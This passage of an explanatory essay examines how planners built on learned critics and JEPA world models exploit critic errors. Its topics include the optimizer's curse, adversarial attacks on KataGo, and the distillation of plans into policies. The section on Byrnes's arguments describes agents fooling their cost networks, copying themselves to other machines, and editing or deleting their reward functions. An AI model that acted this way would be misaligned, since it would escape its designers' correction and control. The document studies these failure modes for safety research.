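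Costs then count several times. A metre of wet ground at step 10 raises the fixed cost of that state, and an accurate critic also includes it in its forecasts for the nine earlier states. If the robot incurs a steady cost c per step and the critic forecasts the discounted sum with γ = 0.99, each state adds c from the fixed cost and 100c from the critic. The critic therefore supplies 99% of the score, and a longer horizon does not reduce that share.

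| Horizon | Critic's share if added at the end | Critic's share if added at every step | Effect of a 1-point error in every forecast, critic at the end | Same error, critic at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 50 | 61% | 99% | 0.61 | 50 |
| 200 | 13% | 99% | 0.13 | 200 |

A uniform error still cancels out, but an error tied to a particular object doesn't. For example, a robot's plan might take it through a dry aisle, halfway along its route, where someone has left out a yellow wet-floor sign. If the planner consults the critic only at the end of the plan, the robot has already passed the sign, and the fixed cost function scores the dry floor directly. If the planner consults the critic at every step, each state with the sign ahead adds another penalty. If the critic's forecast is 50 points too high in each of ten such states, it adds 500 points to a route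 with no water on it.

LeCun may not have meant the formula literally. He says the total is "generally" such a sum, and he wants the critic to anticipate long-term outcomes without long simulations, which suits a single forecast at the end. There is less double counting with his simplest critic, which predicts the fixed cost at one later moment and supplies half the score when costs are steady. The configurator can also lower the critic's weight. For a critic that represents a sub-goal, a term at every step can be useful because it favours early progress.

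Errors don't have to accumulate along a path. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that corrects a controller's commands, and compares it with a planner that looks one step ahead. Without a discount, that planner can lose up to 2Nε over N decisions. The filter sums its learned constraint along the whole path, which leaves only the errors at the two ends, which total at most 2ε. In exchange, the filter has to allow some slack in the constraint, and nothing limits the total slack in advance.

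### Why a longer horizon is not a free cure

A long horizon reduces the share of the score that comes from a critic at the end of the plan, but it also gives the simulation more steps in which to go wrong. The bound assumed an exact world model, whereas the world model in LeCun's agent is a trained network. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that the simulation departs from what would really happen and never recovers. The chance that it is still right after H steps is 0.99^H, or 90%, 61% and 13% for the three horizons, the same as the critic's shares at γ = 0.99. So when a planner looks 200 steps ahead to reduce the critic's share to 13%, its simulation has only a 13% chance of ending in the right place.

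Once the simulation goes wrong, both parts of the score become less accurate, because the fixed cost function and the critic are scoring states that will never occur. The bound of Sikchi and colleagues has a term for each effect, and both terms grow with the number of simulated steps until discounting outweighs the growth. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a similar bound. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that looking further ahead helps when the critic's error outweighs the world model's, which they expect when data are scarce. Their experiments on simulated robots are consistent with this.

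A newer theory deals with the kind of world model that LeCun favours, a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Its encoder outputs a list of numbers called a representation, and its predictor forecasts the next representation rather than the next image. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, study planners that choose the actions whose predicted end state is closest to a goal. They measure regret, the probability of reaching the goal that the agent loses by planning with an imperfect model. For a plan of T steps, they prove:

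regret ≤ 2T·k·√R

Here R measures the model's error in training, and k depends on how common the states are in the data. Because R is under a square root, a plan ten times as long needs a model with a hundredth of the error to keep the same guarantee. The proof assumes that each action has one possible result. The bound is uninformative once the right-hand side exceeds 1, since a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

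Cui and colleagues also ran a planner on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. It succeeded in 64.0% of trials at a horizon of 25 steps, 24.7% at 50 and 6.7% at 75. Combining features from two encoder layers raised these rates to at best 77.3%, 33.3% and 14.0%. Longer tasks are harder for other reasons too, so the decline doesn't measure prediction error alone. The planner had no critic to forecast later costs, so errors in such forecasts cannot explain the decline.

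An older set of experiments tested planning with both a learned model and a critic. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, took apart MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model of each game. They trained versions of it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and a small form of Go. On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the full system, the median scores were:

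| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Computing training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100 |

Planning mattered most during training. The trained policy still scored about 90 when tested without search, although search remained crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum. By contrast, Bertsekas reports that AlphaZero plays far better with search than with its policy network alone. AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game, and deep search helps more in Go and chess than in most Atari games.

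More search sometimes made MuZero worse. Its median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the usual setting. In unfamiliar mazes of a Pac-Man-like game, scores began to fall at 125 simulations with the learned model. They also fell with an exact simulator, but not until 3,125 simulations.

Hamrick and colleagues then isolated the critic by combining the exact simulator with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy's suggestions. This left the value network as the only trained part in use, and performance fell sharply. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent did much worse than the policy alone. The researchers suggest that the value network made larger errors about moves the policy rarely made, which the search now had to consider. An exact model doesn't make up for a critic's errors like these when the search is shallow.

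### Planners without a hand-written cost

Most planners built on JEPA models so far have no hand-written cost term for safety or comfort. The designers supply a picture of the goal, the encoder turns it into a representation, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a similar representation. People wrote the distance formula, but a trained network produces every number that goes into it. If the warehouse robot planned from a daylight photograph of a box in its bay, and the encoder gave a lot of weight to lighting, a plan that left the box a metre short in daylight could score better than one that delivered it after dark.

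In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues (2026) trained the distance between a state and a goal to work as a critic. Their fixed cost is 1 point for every step on which the agent has not reached the goal, and they trained the encoder so that the distance approximates the discounted sum of those points. They used random trajectories and gave more weight to errors where the outcome was better than forecast, which pushes the estimate toward the better routes in the data.

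The planner was tested on three tasks. In two of them, the agent had to go through a door in a wall, moving in small or large steps. In the third, it had to cross a maze whose layout was not in the training data. The versions differed mainly in their encoder.

| How the encoder was trained | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| To predict the next representation | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
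| Value, ordinary distance | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Value, distance that can differ by direction | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Value and prediction together, same distance | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

The best version beat the prediction-trained baseline on all three tasks, but it failed in more than a third of the mazes. Training for value with the ordinary distance made the maze results worse. Adding the prediction objective also hurt performance, so a representation that is good for predicting is not necessarily good for scoring plans.

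Destrade and colleagues think the learned distances are least accurate far from the goal, because the training data contain few distant pairs and discounting shrinks the differences between their values. In the best version γ was 0.93, so moving from 15 steps away to 5 changes the correct value about 26 times as much as moving from 60 steps away to 50. A small error can easily hide the second difference. This inaccuracy matters because a critic is most useful for the part of the route the planner cannot simulate. The experiments measured only whether the agent reached the goal, so they cannot show whether the failures came from random errors or from a consistent preference for something else.

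*Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned score for the whole path to LeWM, a small JEPA model whose planner scores plans only by the distance between the predicted end state and the goal. For each step on the predicted path, an extra network takes in the state, the change to the next state, the remaining gap to the goal and the position in the sequence. It gives each step a cost and averages the costs. A learned cost can therefore act on every part of the path, as in LeCun's formula read literally.

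The network learned from pairs in which it had to give an expert's path a lower cost than a worse alternative. Some alternatives paired the expert's path with the wrong goal, and others added noise to the middle of the path but left its ends unchanged. The rest were the planner's own failures, collected after each round of training.

The combined score raised success from 96% to 99% on Push-T, from 74% to 88% on a cube-moving task, from 86% to 93% with a simulated arm, and from 87% to 94% in a two-room maze. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 10 for LeWM, and collisions fell from four to two. Huang and colleagues treat the real-robot result as preliminary because it comes from so few trials.

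They also scaled the learned cost by how much it varied between candidate plans, which let them directly control its influence on the choice of plan. Depending on the task, its spread was between half and four-fifths that of the end-state distance. Success averaged 80.3% with the learned cost alone, 89.0% with the distance alone and 93.5% with both.

In another test, the researchers disturbed the middle of a path without moving its ends. The learned cost rose in every comparison on three tasks and in 96% of comparisons on the fourth, so the network responds to how the agent gets to the goal. But like a critic inferred from experts' behaviour, it could learn an incidental habit, such as walking around yellow signs. This would not show up in the success rates, because a robot that took a needless detour but still reached its bay would count as a success.

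## What happens when the planner searches for plans the critic likes

The limits on a planner's losses depend on the critic's largest error, and the robot is more likely to meet an error of that size when it searches for plans than when it picks them at random. The planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the lowest score. A plan can score low either because it is good or because the critic underestimates its cost, so the chosen plan tends to be one whose cost the critic underestimates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

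Suppose the warehouse robot can choose between routes that are equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best-scoring of 10 routes looks 1.5 points better than it is, rising to 2.5 points for 100 routes and 3.2 for 1,000. A plan's optimism is how much worse it turns out than its score predicted. Optimism grows here even though the critic is just as accurate, because a longer list of routes is likely to include a larger error in some route's favor.

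Optimism does no harm in this example, since every route costs the same. If the true costs vary as much as the errors do, on average half of the best-scoring route's lead over the average route is real. The best-scoring of 10 routes is then truly 1.1 points better than the average route, and the best-scoring of 1,000 is 2.3 points better, so a wider search still helps.

That result depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that one route in 1,000 falls into a blind spot, where the critic misses 100 points of cost.

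| Routes compared | Winner's average optimism with bell-curve errors and equal true costs | Chance that at least one route is in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | Over 99.9% |

Once such a route is on the list, the planner will almost certainly choose it, because no accurately scored route can beat one with a 100-point error in its favor. This rarely happens when a robot compares 10 routes, but it nearly always happens when the robot compares 10,000. Real routes overlap and share many of their errors, so 10,000 of them give fewer than 10,000 independent chances of such an error. Still, blind spots would explain why MuZero's scores fell in unfamiliar mazes when Hamrick and colleagues gave it more simulations.

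### Following the slope of the error

A planner that uses gradients doesn't have to wait for a favourable error to turn up on its list. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost minus its optimism. The direction in which a plan a improves fastest then has two parts:

−∇(predicted cost)(a) = −∇(true cost)(a) + ∇(optimism)(a)

Each step of the search lowers the plan's true cost, increases how much the critic underestimates that cost, or does both. The planner is given only the combined effect. Early in the search, a poor plan has plenty of true cost to remove. Later, most of the remaining improvement in the critic's estimate may come from the critic's error.

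A rough calculation shows how much further gradient search can inflate the critic's score than random search. A 50-step plan with a speed and a steering angle at each step contains 100 numbers. Suppose a small change in any one of them can shift the critic's error by up to half a point either way, and that these effects add up. In a random plan they mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 3.5 points, and the critic overrates the best-scoring of 1,000 equally good random plans by about 11.5 points. Gradient search can change all 100 numbers in the directions that raise the score, so the critic overrates the plan by 50 points. Image classifiers have the same weakness, since many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a confident wrong label.

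Liu and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot plans from overhead images. They used H-JEPA, a world model that plans at three time scales, and froze its weights. At 720 points where the robot had to replan, they stopped the gradient search after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps, carried out each plan from the same simulator state, and measured the robot's final error as the squared distance between its representation and the target's. This executed error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and to 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout. Optimism, the gap between the two, therefore grew from 8.6 to 16.7, and after 90 steps the model predicted an error of only about 7.

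In a second test, they took 300 states and gave the same frozen model eight plans to rank from each of three sources: the gradient search, recorded action sequences that had started from similar states, and a proposal network that had learned from such records to suggest actions for a given goal.

| Source of the eight plans | Correlation between predicted and true ranking | How often the model picked the best plan | True error of the picked plan | Average optimism |
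|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time. The model could thus tell better plans from worse ones when they resembled its training data, but it lost that ability on the plans its own search had produced. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, since eight plans that have all been pushed to a very low score differ little from one another, but that doesn't explain the optimism figures.

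The scorer in these tests combines a frozen world model with a hand-written distance to the goal. It wasn't trained to predict future cost, so it isn't a critic in the sense used here. The experiments therefore give direct evidence about searching against a learned model, but only indirect evidence about critics. Still, the gradient formula holds whatever the source of the error, and a critic adds errors of its own.

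A consistent error in the critic can amount to a learned value when the planner exploits it, but random errors don't. Suppose the critic tracks yellow signs instead of wet floors. If the robot has only three routes to compare, they may all pass the same number of signs, and the critic's bias has no effect. With 10,000 routes, the planner can find the one that passes the fewest signs, however wet the floor, so search turns a slight bias in the critic into competent pursuit of a proxy.

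The maze data are weak evidence of such a direction. In failed runs, 14.3% of the intermediate targets the top level chose were within 0.8 metres of a wall, compared with 7.1% in successful runs, and some were inside the wall. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the model consistently overrates such places, and targets near walls may simply be harder to reach.

### Two networks to fool

Byrnes made a broader version of this argument in 2023, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun suggests giving the agent social drives but doesn't say how to program them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. In his version, people rate frames of the robot's video on questions such as whether somebody nearby is in pain. The designers train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it, and build it into the fixed cost.

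Two networks now have to generalize beyond their training data. The frozen rating network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and its errors are an outer alignment problem. The critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried, and its errors are an inner alignment problem.

All trained networks struggle with unfamiliar inputs to some degree. Byrnes worries that the agent makes both problems adversarial, because its own search seeks out the inputs on which the networks go wrong. In his example for the fixed cost, an agent discovers that films of happy people lower its cost. It starts to make such films, and finds that certain odd textures lower the cost even more. Freezing the network's weights doesn't prevent this, because the agent changes only the network's inputs. In his example for the critic, an agent can invent new technology, so it can consider plans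 that don't resemble any record. If the critic gives one of these plans far too low a cost, the search is likely to find it, and the agent can't tell it from a brilliant idea by its score.

One reader objected that LeCun's cost module works on internal representations rather than raw video. Byrnes answered that this might help the rating network somewhat but would solve neither problem, and that people would find such representations harder to label. For the warehouse robot, the part of the argument about the critic matters more, because the robot's three fixed terms cover physical facts that sensors can largely measure. But the planner must use those terms to score predicted states, so its search can also exploit the world model, as it did in the maze.

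Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, applies the argument to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. He stresses that these agents generally consult the learned value function before they act, and that the reward function corrects it only afterwards. The correction comes too late if the plan is to copy the agent to another computer or to edit the reward function.

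His clearest example of a critic overruling a reward is a person who refuses an addictive drug that the brain's reward system would score as good. Similarly, someone already addicted may take a medicine that blocks the reward. Most people would applaud both choices, but a designer who had written the reward function to determine what the agent wants would have lost control of the outcome.

This fits LeCun's agent only in part. His planner applies the fixed cost to every state it simulates, so with a critic at the end of the plan, it relies on the critic alone only for what lies beyond the horizon. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026), which counts AMI Labs among the efforts it warns about, makes a point that needs the same qualification. Byrnes notes that in most planning agents of this type, a reward term that has never been triggered doesn't affect the agent's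 current goals, so a sufficiently capable agent might delete the term before it matters. In LeCun's agent, the collision term would respond to a simulated collision even if the robot had never had a real one. But a critic trained on collision-free records would have no collision costs to learn from.

Other alignment researchers think the problem comes from having one part of an agent propose plans and another part grade them. If the agent is built only to get high grades, it has no reason to prefer a good plan to one that misleads the grader into giving the same grade. Even simple goals have this problem, because a network that recognises when a box is in its bay will still have inputs that fool it. Making the grader more capable helps only if the search doesn't become more capable too. These researchers would rather build agents that use their judgement to choose between sensible options,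 as a person does when comparing three jobs, than agents that search for whatever plan gets the highest grade.

The argument is strongest for a search through every possible plan, which no real planner does. How severe the curse becomes is an empirical question that depends on how many plans the agent compares, how unusual they are, and whether the critic has blind spots among the plans the search can reach.

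### Blind spots in a superhuman Go program

The board game Go makes errors in learned evaluation unusually easy to isolate. The rules define a win exactly, and a program can compute exactly what each move does to the board, so neither a badly written goal nor a faulty world model can explain a misjudged position. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program when researchers attacked it, combines tree search with a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.

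Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The program learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. A visit in the table is one pass of KataGo's search through the tree.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
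|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99%, and it often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

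*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a smaller gap. In one textbook problem, Black can save a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. A network valued one position in this problem at 0.99 for White, where 1 is a certain win. The researchers suspect that the network misjudged the position because the pattern was too rare in the training games.

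The Go results support the claim that a learned evaluation can be very accurate on average and still contain large errors that a search can find. The attacker needed less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. But the attacker was another player with its own goal. KataGo's own search wasn't directed at forming rings, and more search made the program harder to beat. A warehouse robot has no opponent steering it towards the errors in its learned evaluation, so whether it reaches them depends on its own planner, as in the maze, or on bad luck.

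### When experience corrects the critic

Optimistic errors tend to correct themselves, which is a good reply to much of this. If the critic rates a route too highly, the robot takes it, records the actual result, and trains on it. If each trip halves the error, a route overrated by 100 points is overrated by only about 3 after five trips. On this view, a planner that favors overrated routes also helps correct the critic.

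In practice, a planner can prevent its own errors from being corrected. *TD-M(PC)²* examines TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots that plans a few steps ahead with a learned world model and uses a critic to estimate the rewards after that. Lin, Wang and colleagues compared the critic's forecasts with the rewards that the agent's fast policy earned. The forecasts were 15% too high for a one-legged hopper with 4 control inputs and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, they were 746% too high when it slid and 2,159% too high when it ran. The agent usually earns more with the planner than with the policy alone, so these figures overstate the forecasts' error for the full agent. The forecasts also showed no sign of converging to the true values.

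This happens because the planner chooses the actions that go into the records, but the critic learns the value of what the fast policy would do next, and the planner often acts differently. Each training label therefore depends partly on the critic's forecasts for actions that seldom appear in the records, and nothing corrects those forecasts when they are too high.

A toy example in the same work illustrates this and is easy to adapt to the warehouse. Suppose the critic rates the north aisle far too highly. From the usual loading dock, the planner can simulate a good southern route in full, so the robot never goes north and the error is never corrected. One day the robot starts from another dock, where both routes extend beyond the planning horizon, and the critic's error sends it north. Without planning, the robot would have followed the critic north on the first day, and that experience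 would have corrected the error.

Experience can't correct an error that destroys the agent or removes the source of future corrections. If the critic underrates the danger of the edge of a loading ramp, the robot is wrecked on its first visit. Byrnes's agent that edits its own reward function has removed the source of future corrections. Experience also can't help an agent whose designers stop its training before deployment. The KataGo copy that faced the attacker had frozen weights, so it kept losing in the same way over many games.

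States that seldom occur in training are a harder case, because even deliberately training on them may repair too little. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training games, after which it defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the improved program. One used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version searching 65,536 visits per move. Another used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones, and won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version searching 512 visits per move.

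Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat each attacker it had met, usually in more than 95% of games when it had enough search. But the final round's attacker won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 visits, and a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation won 81% when the defender used 512 visits. Replacing the network with a vision transformer didn't help either.

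Apart from the trick with the two stones, these attacks are all variations on capturing a ring, and a human player can easily answer each one. The program seems to have learned each variation more or less separately. So visiting a state corrects a critic's forecast for that state and for any others the network treats as similar, which may be far fewer than a person would expect. If the warehouse robot learns that one dry aisle with a yellow sign is safe, it may still avoid the next one.

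### Pessimistic critics and familiar plans

Designers can make the search less eager to exploit errors. One method is to train several critics from different starting weights and to distrust a plan on which they disagree. With costs, the planner can use the highest forecast of the group, or add a penalty to the average:

pessimistic forecast = average forecast + β · spread of the forecasts

The number β sets how cautious the agent is. Fujimoto and colleagues use a simple version of this idea in training, where they take the more pessimistic of two critics' forecasts for the label.

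The benefit can be large when the critics err independently. A single critic with bell-curve errors underestimates a plan's cost by more than two standard deviations about once in 44 plans. Five independent critics would all do so on the same plan about 6 times in a billion. But critics that learn from the same records also learn the same proxies, and disagreement is a poor warning of a learned value they share. If yellow signs always stood beside water in training, five critics may all forecast a low cost for a wet aisle without a sign. Because their forecasts agree, the penalty stays near zero and the robot drives into the water.

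Another method keeps the agent close to actions it has evidence about. Lin, Wang and colleagues repair TD-MPC2 by adding a training term that rewards the fast policy for resembling the planner's recorded actions, so the critic's labels rely less on actions missing from the records. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks and more than doubled the average score across 14 humanoid tasks, although the average gain on seven other tasks was slight. The repaired agent also moved more cautiously than the original, whose exaggerated movements matched its inflated forecasts. In two further tests, a version whose policy only copied the planner and ignored the critic did nearly as well, which suggests that staying near the data accounted for most of the improvement.

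Liu and colleagues apply a similar restraint to the plan itself. Their proposal network suggests a set of plans, a short gradient search adjusts each of them, and the frozen world model picks the best. During the adjustment, an anchor adds a penalty for moving away from the original suggestion:

score during search = predicted cost + λ · average squared change in the actions

In the maze, the original gradient search of up to 90 steps reached the goal in 67.6% of episodes. Choosing from a pool of unadjusted proposals raised this to 78.7%. Taking five anchored steps on a smaller pool raised it to 89.1%, with a twenty-sixth of the planning computation of the original search. In a separate test on one of the models, success rose from 84.0% without adjustment to 94.7% after two steps, then fell to 90.7% after 20.

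Both methods discourage the planner from trying new plans. Suppose a new aisle opens in the warehouse and offers a shorter route. There are no records of this route yet, and the critics' forecasts for it average 10 points with a spread of 6. Their forecasts for the familiar route average 15 with a spread of 1. With β = 2, the new route scores 22 and the old one 17. The robot picks the lower score, so it keeps to the old route and never collects the records that would bring the forecasts for the new one closer together. An anchor has a similar effect when the best plan is far from every proposal.

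How much this matters depends on the job. Liu and colleagues' anchored planner also beat the original on 50 new tasks, by 92.0% to 74.7%, but those tasks required new routes, not new kinds of behaviour. A warehouse robot needs little more than new routes. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar plans, but he points out that people want planning agents largely because they can find ideas nobody has had before. He expects developers disappointed with a cautious agent to turn the penalty down until the original problem returns. A laboratory that wanted inventions from its agent would have a strong reason to do this, though a delivery company would have little.

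## How planning is distilled into a fast policy

Planning against a learned score is slow as well as risky. In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed the gradient search that plans with H-JEPA, the world model in which Liu and colleagues had measured growing optimism. On long tasks, the search took about 97% of the running time, and episodes in the four-legged robot's maze averaged between 79 and 93 seconds on a data-centre chip.

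LeCun's remedy is the distilled policy. In an April talk, LeCun (2022) called the step "Compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1". The agent first runs the planner from the current state s[0]. It keeps the best action sequence it finds, ǎ[0] to ǎ[T], together with the states s[1] to s[T] that the world model predicts along the way. Training then changes the policy's weights so that its outputs resemble the planned actions:

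loss = D(ǎ[0], A(s[0])) + D(ǎ[1], A(s[1])) + … + D(ǎ[T], A(s[T]))

D is a divergence, a number that grows as two actions become less alike. It can be the squared difference for a steering angle, or the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the planner's move when there are only a few moves to choose from. One plan supplies a label for every step, including steps the robot never carries out because it plans again from new sensor readings. Only s[0] comes from perception and the later states are predictions, so the policy also trains on situations that the world model got wrong.

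The trained policy can then act directly or draft a plan for the next search. To draft one, LeCun has it take turns with the world model:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], ã[t])

ã[t+1] = A(s[t+1])

Suppose the policy has wrongly learned to steer the robot across ten metres of wet floor. If the planner checks the policy's proposed route before the robot moves, it simulates the route, adds 50 penalty points for the wet floor, and searches for a route with a lower total penalty. But if the robot carries out the policy's output directly, nothing scores the move until the robot is already driving through the water.

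The check on a draft is limited by the search that follows. A gradient search moves away from the draft in small steps. If the dry aisle is on the other side of a shelf, the search may never reach it, because every route in between hits the shelf and gets the 100-point penalty. A planner that also samples routes unrelated to the draft has a better chance of finding the aisle.

### What a list of actions leaves out

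The policy's training data contain states and actions but no costs. A record might show that the robot turned left at a junction, but not that the turn saved 50 points or that the saving came from the wet-floor term. Any rule that produces the same actions in the same states has the same loss.

In the warehouse, water and yellow signs always appeared together, so the policy can match the planner's detours by avoiding either one. At an unmarked spill, the planner still takes the detour if the world model predicts the water. A policy that learned to avoid yellow drives into the spill, and it also steers around a forgotten sign on dry floor. This is goal misgeneralization, because every training label was correct. The policy in the CoinRun experiment failed in a similar way when it ran to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin.

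A critic can learn the same proxy, but its training labels are costs, so the first trip through an unmarked spill shows that the critic's forecast was too low. The policy learns nothing from that trip, because no planner ran to produce an action to compare with the policy's own. The policy is corrected only if the agent plans in that aisle.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, created a misleading cue on purpose. They showed some policies the expert's previous action, which in three Atari games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Experts often repeat what they have just done, so copying the last action is a good way to predict the next. All the policies made almost no errors on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the policies with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better than those without it and yet played worse. The researchers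 point to the same pattern in an earlier study of simulated driving. A network that could see the car's recent path matched the demonstrations more closely, but averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for a network that could not.

A close match with the planner's recorded actions is therefore weak evidence that a policy responds to the same features as the planner did. De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that brings rewards back in. They train one network that can act with any subset of its input features switched off, then run it with different subsets to find which earns the most reward. The warehouse robot could make some trips without colour and others without reflections from water, and its designers could compare the fixed costs of those trips. This method requires a list of separate features and some aisles in which the two cues conflict.

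Planning at decision time can also help. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) tested this with a number that accompanied high reward in training and was absent afterwards. In all three test environments, an agent that planned before acting performed as well as a policy that had never seen the misleading number.

### Averaging, drift and inherited errors

Some failures of a distilled policy come from incompetence, not from any preference. Suppose a pallet stands in the middle of an aisle, and the planner passes it a metre to the left in half the records and a metre to the right in the other half. If the divergence is squared difference, the best single output is the average of the two, which sends the robot into the pallet.

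Li and colleagues measured this effect on Push-T, a block-pushing task, with a network that proposes 32 plans at once. When the agent used the world model to pick the best proposal, it succeeded in 48% of trials. Averaging the proposals instead brought the first actions closer to the recorded ones, but success fell to 28%. A policy can avoid this problem by proposing several actions or by learning a distribution with more than one peak.

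A distilled policy can also be incompetent because it drifts away from the states in the planner's records. Those records cover the states that the planner reaches, and a small steering error can take the policy somewhere else, where its next output is more likely to be wrong too. Suppose the policy makes a wrong move on 1% of steps and never returns to familiar states. It would then be in unfamiliar states for an average of 37 steps of a 100-step trip and 114 steps of a 200-step trip. If it could recover at once, those averages would fall to 1 step and 2 steps.

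Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the standard remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The policy drives for part of the time, and the expert labels the states that result with the actions it would have taken there. In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the behaviour in round t is a mixture:

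behaviour = β(t)·expert + (1 − β(t))·policy

The next policy trains on the labelled states from all rounds so far. The original experiments used a human expert for a kart-racing game and a near-optimal planner for Super Mario Bros. A planner suits this job well because it can label any number of awkward states. Ahn, Mhammedi and Mania (2022), in *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning*, studied a related method for systems with linear dynamics and constraints. They proved an upper limit on how many planner runs the method needs, and it beat plain copying in their simulations.

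Whether DAgger also removes a false cue depends on where the cue comes from. A dashboard light that comes on with the brakes depends on the driver's own actions. Once the policy drives, it reaches states in which the light is off but the expert would brake, and the mistake shows up in the new labels. Staff put out yellow signs regardless of who is driving, so the policy can drive for months without meeting a wet aisle that has no sign.

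DAgger brings the policy closer to the planner, including the planner's mistakes. If the critic overestimates the cost behind yellow signs, the planner makes needless detours and the policy learns them from the planner's labels. A low loss then means that the policy has copied the critic's error. The error is now in both networks, and repairing the critic does not change the policy's weights.

Copying the planner removes some of its errors. If noise in the critic makes the planner brake slightly too early on some trips and slightly too late on others, the policy learns roughly the average, which may be about right. Errors that are always in the same direction do not cancel. Distillation can therefore filter out much of the critic's noise while keeping its learned values.

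### What chess programs lose without search

In chess, researchers can measure how much playing strength depends on search by testing the same program with and without it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues distilled Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, into a network that does no search. They ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken 24 years without parallel computing. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

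They then held a tournament that also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. The ratings use the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 10 points in 11 games.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 and the network trained on it | – | 2299 | 2711 |

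The distilled network trails its teacher by 412 points, for an expected score of about 9%. AlphaZero's policy network has an expected score below 2% against the full program. The last row is a looser comparison than the other two because Stockfish also had access to earlier moves in the game. The distilled network still played at grandmaster level against people in fast online games. A policy can therefore seem excellent to its users even when it is far weaker than its planner.

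Ruoss and colleagues also compared training signals, using a smaller network. It solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles when trained on the value of every legal move, and 65.7% when trained only on Stockfish's preferred move. This difference seems to come mostly from the amount of data, rather than from leaving values out of the labels. A position has about 30 legal moves but only one preferred move, so the first network had far more data. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers gave both networks the same amount.

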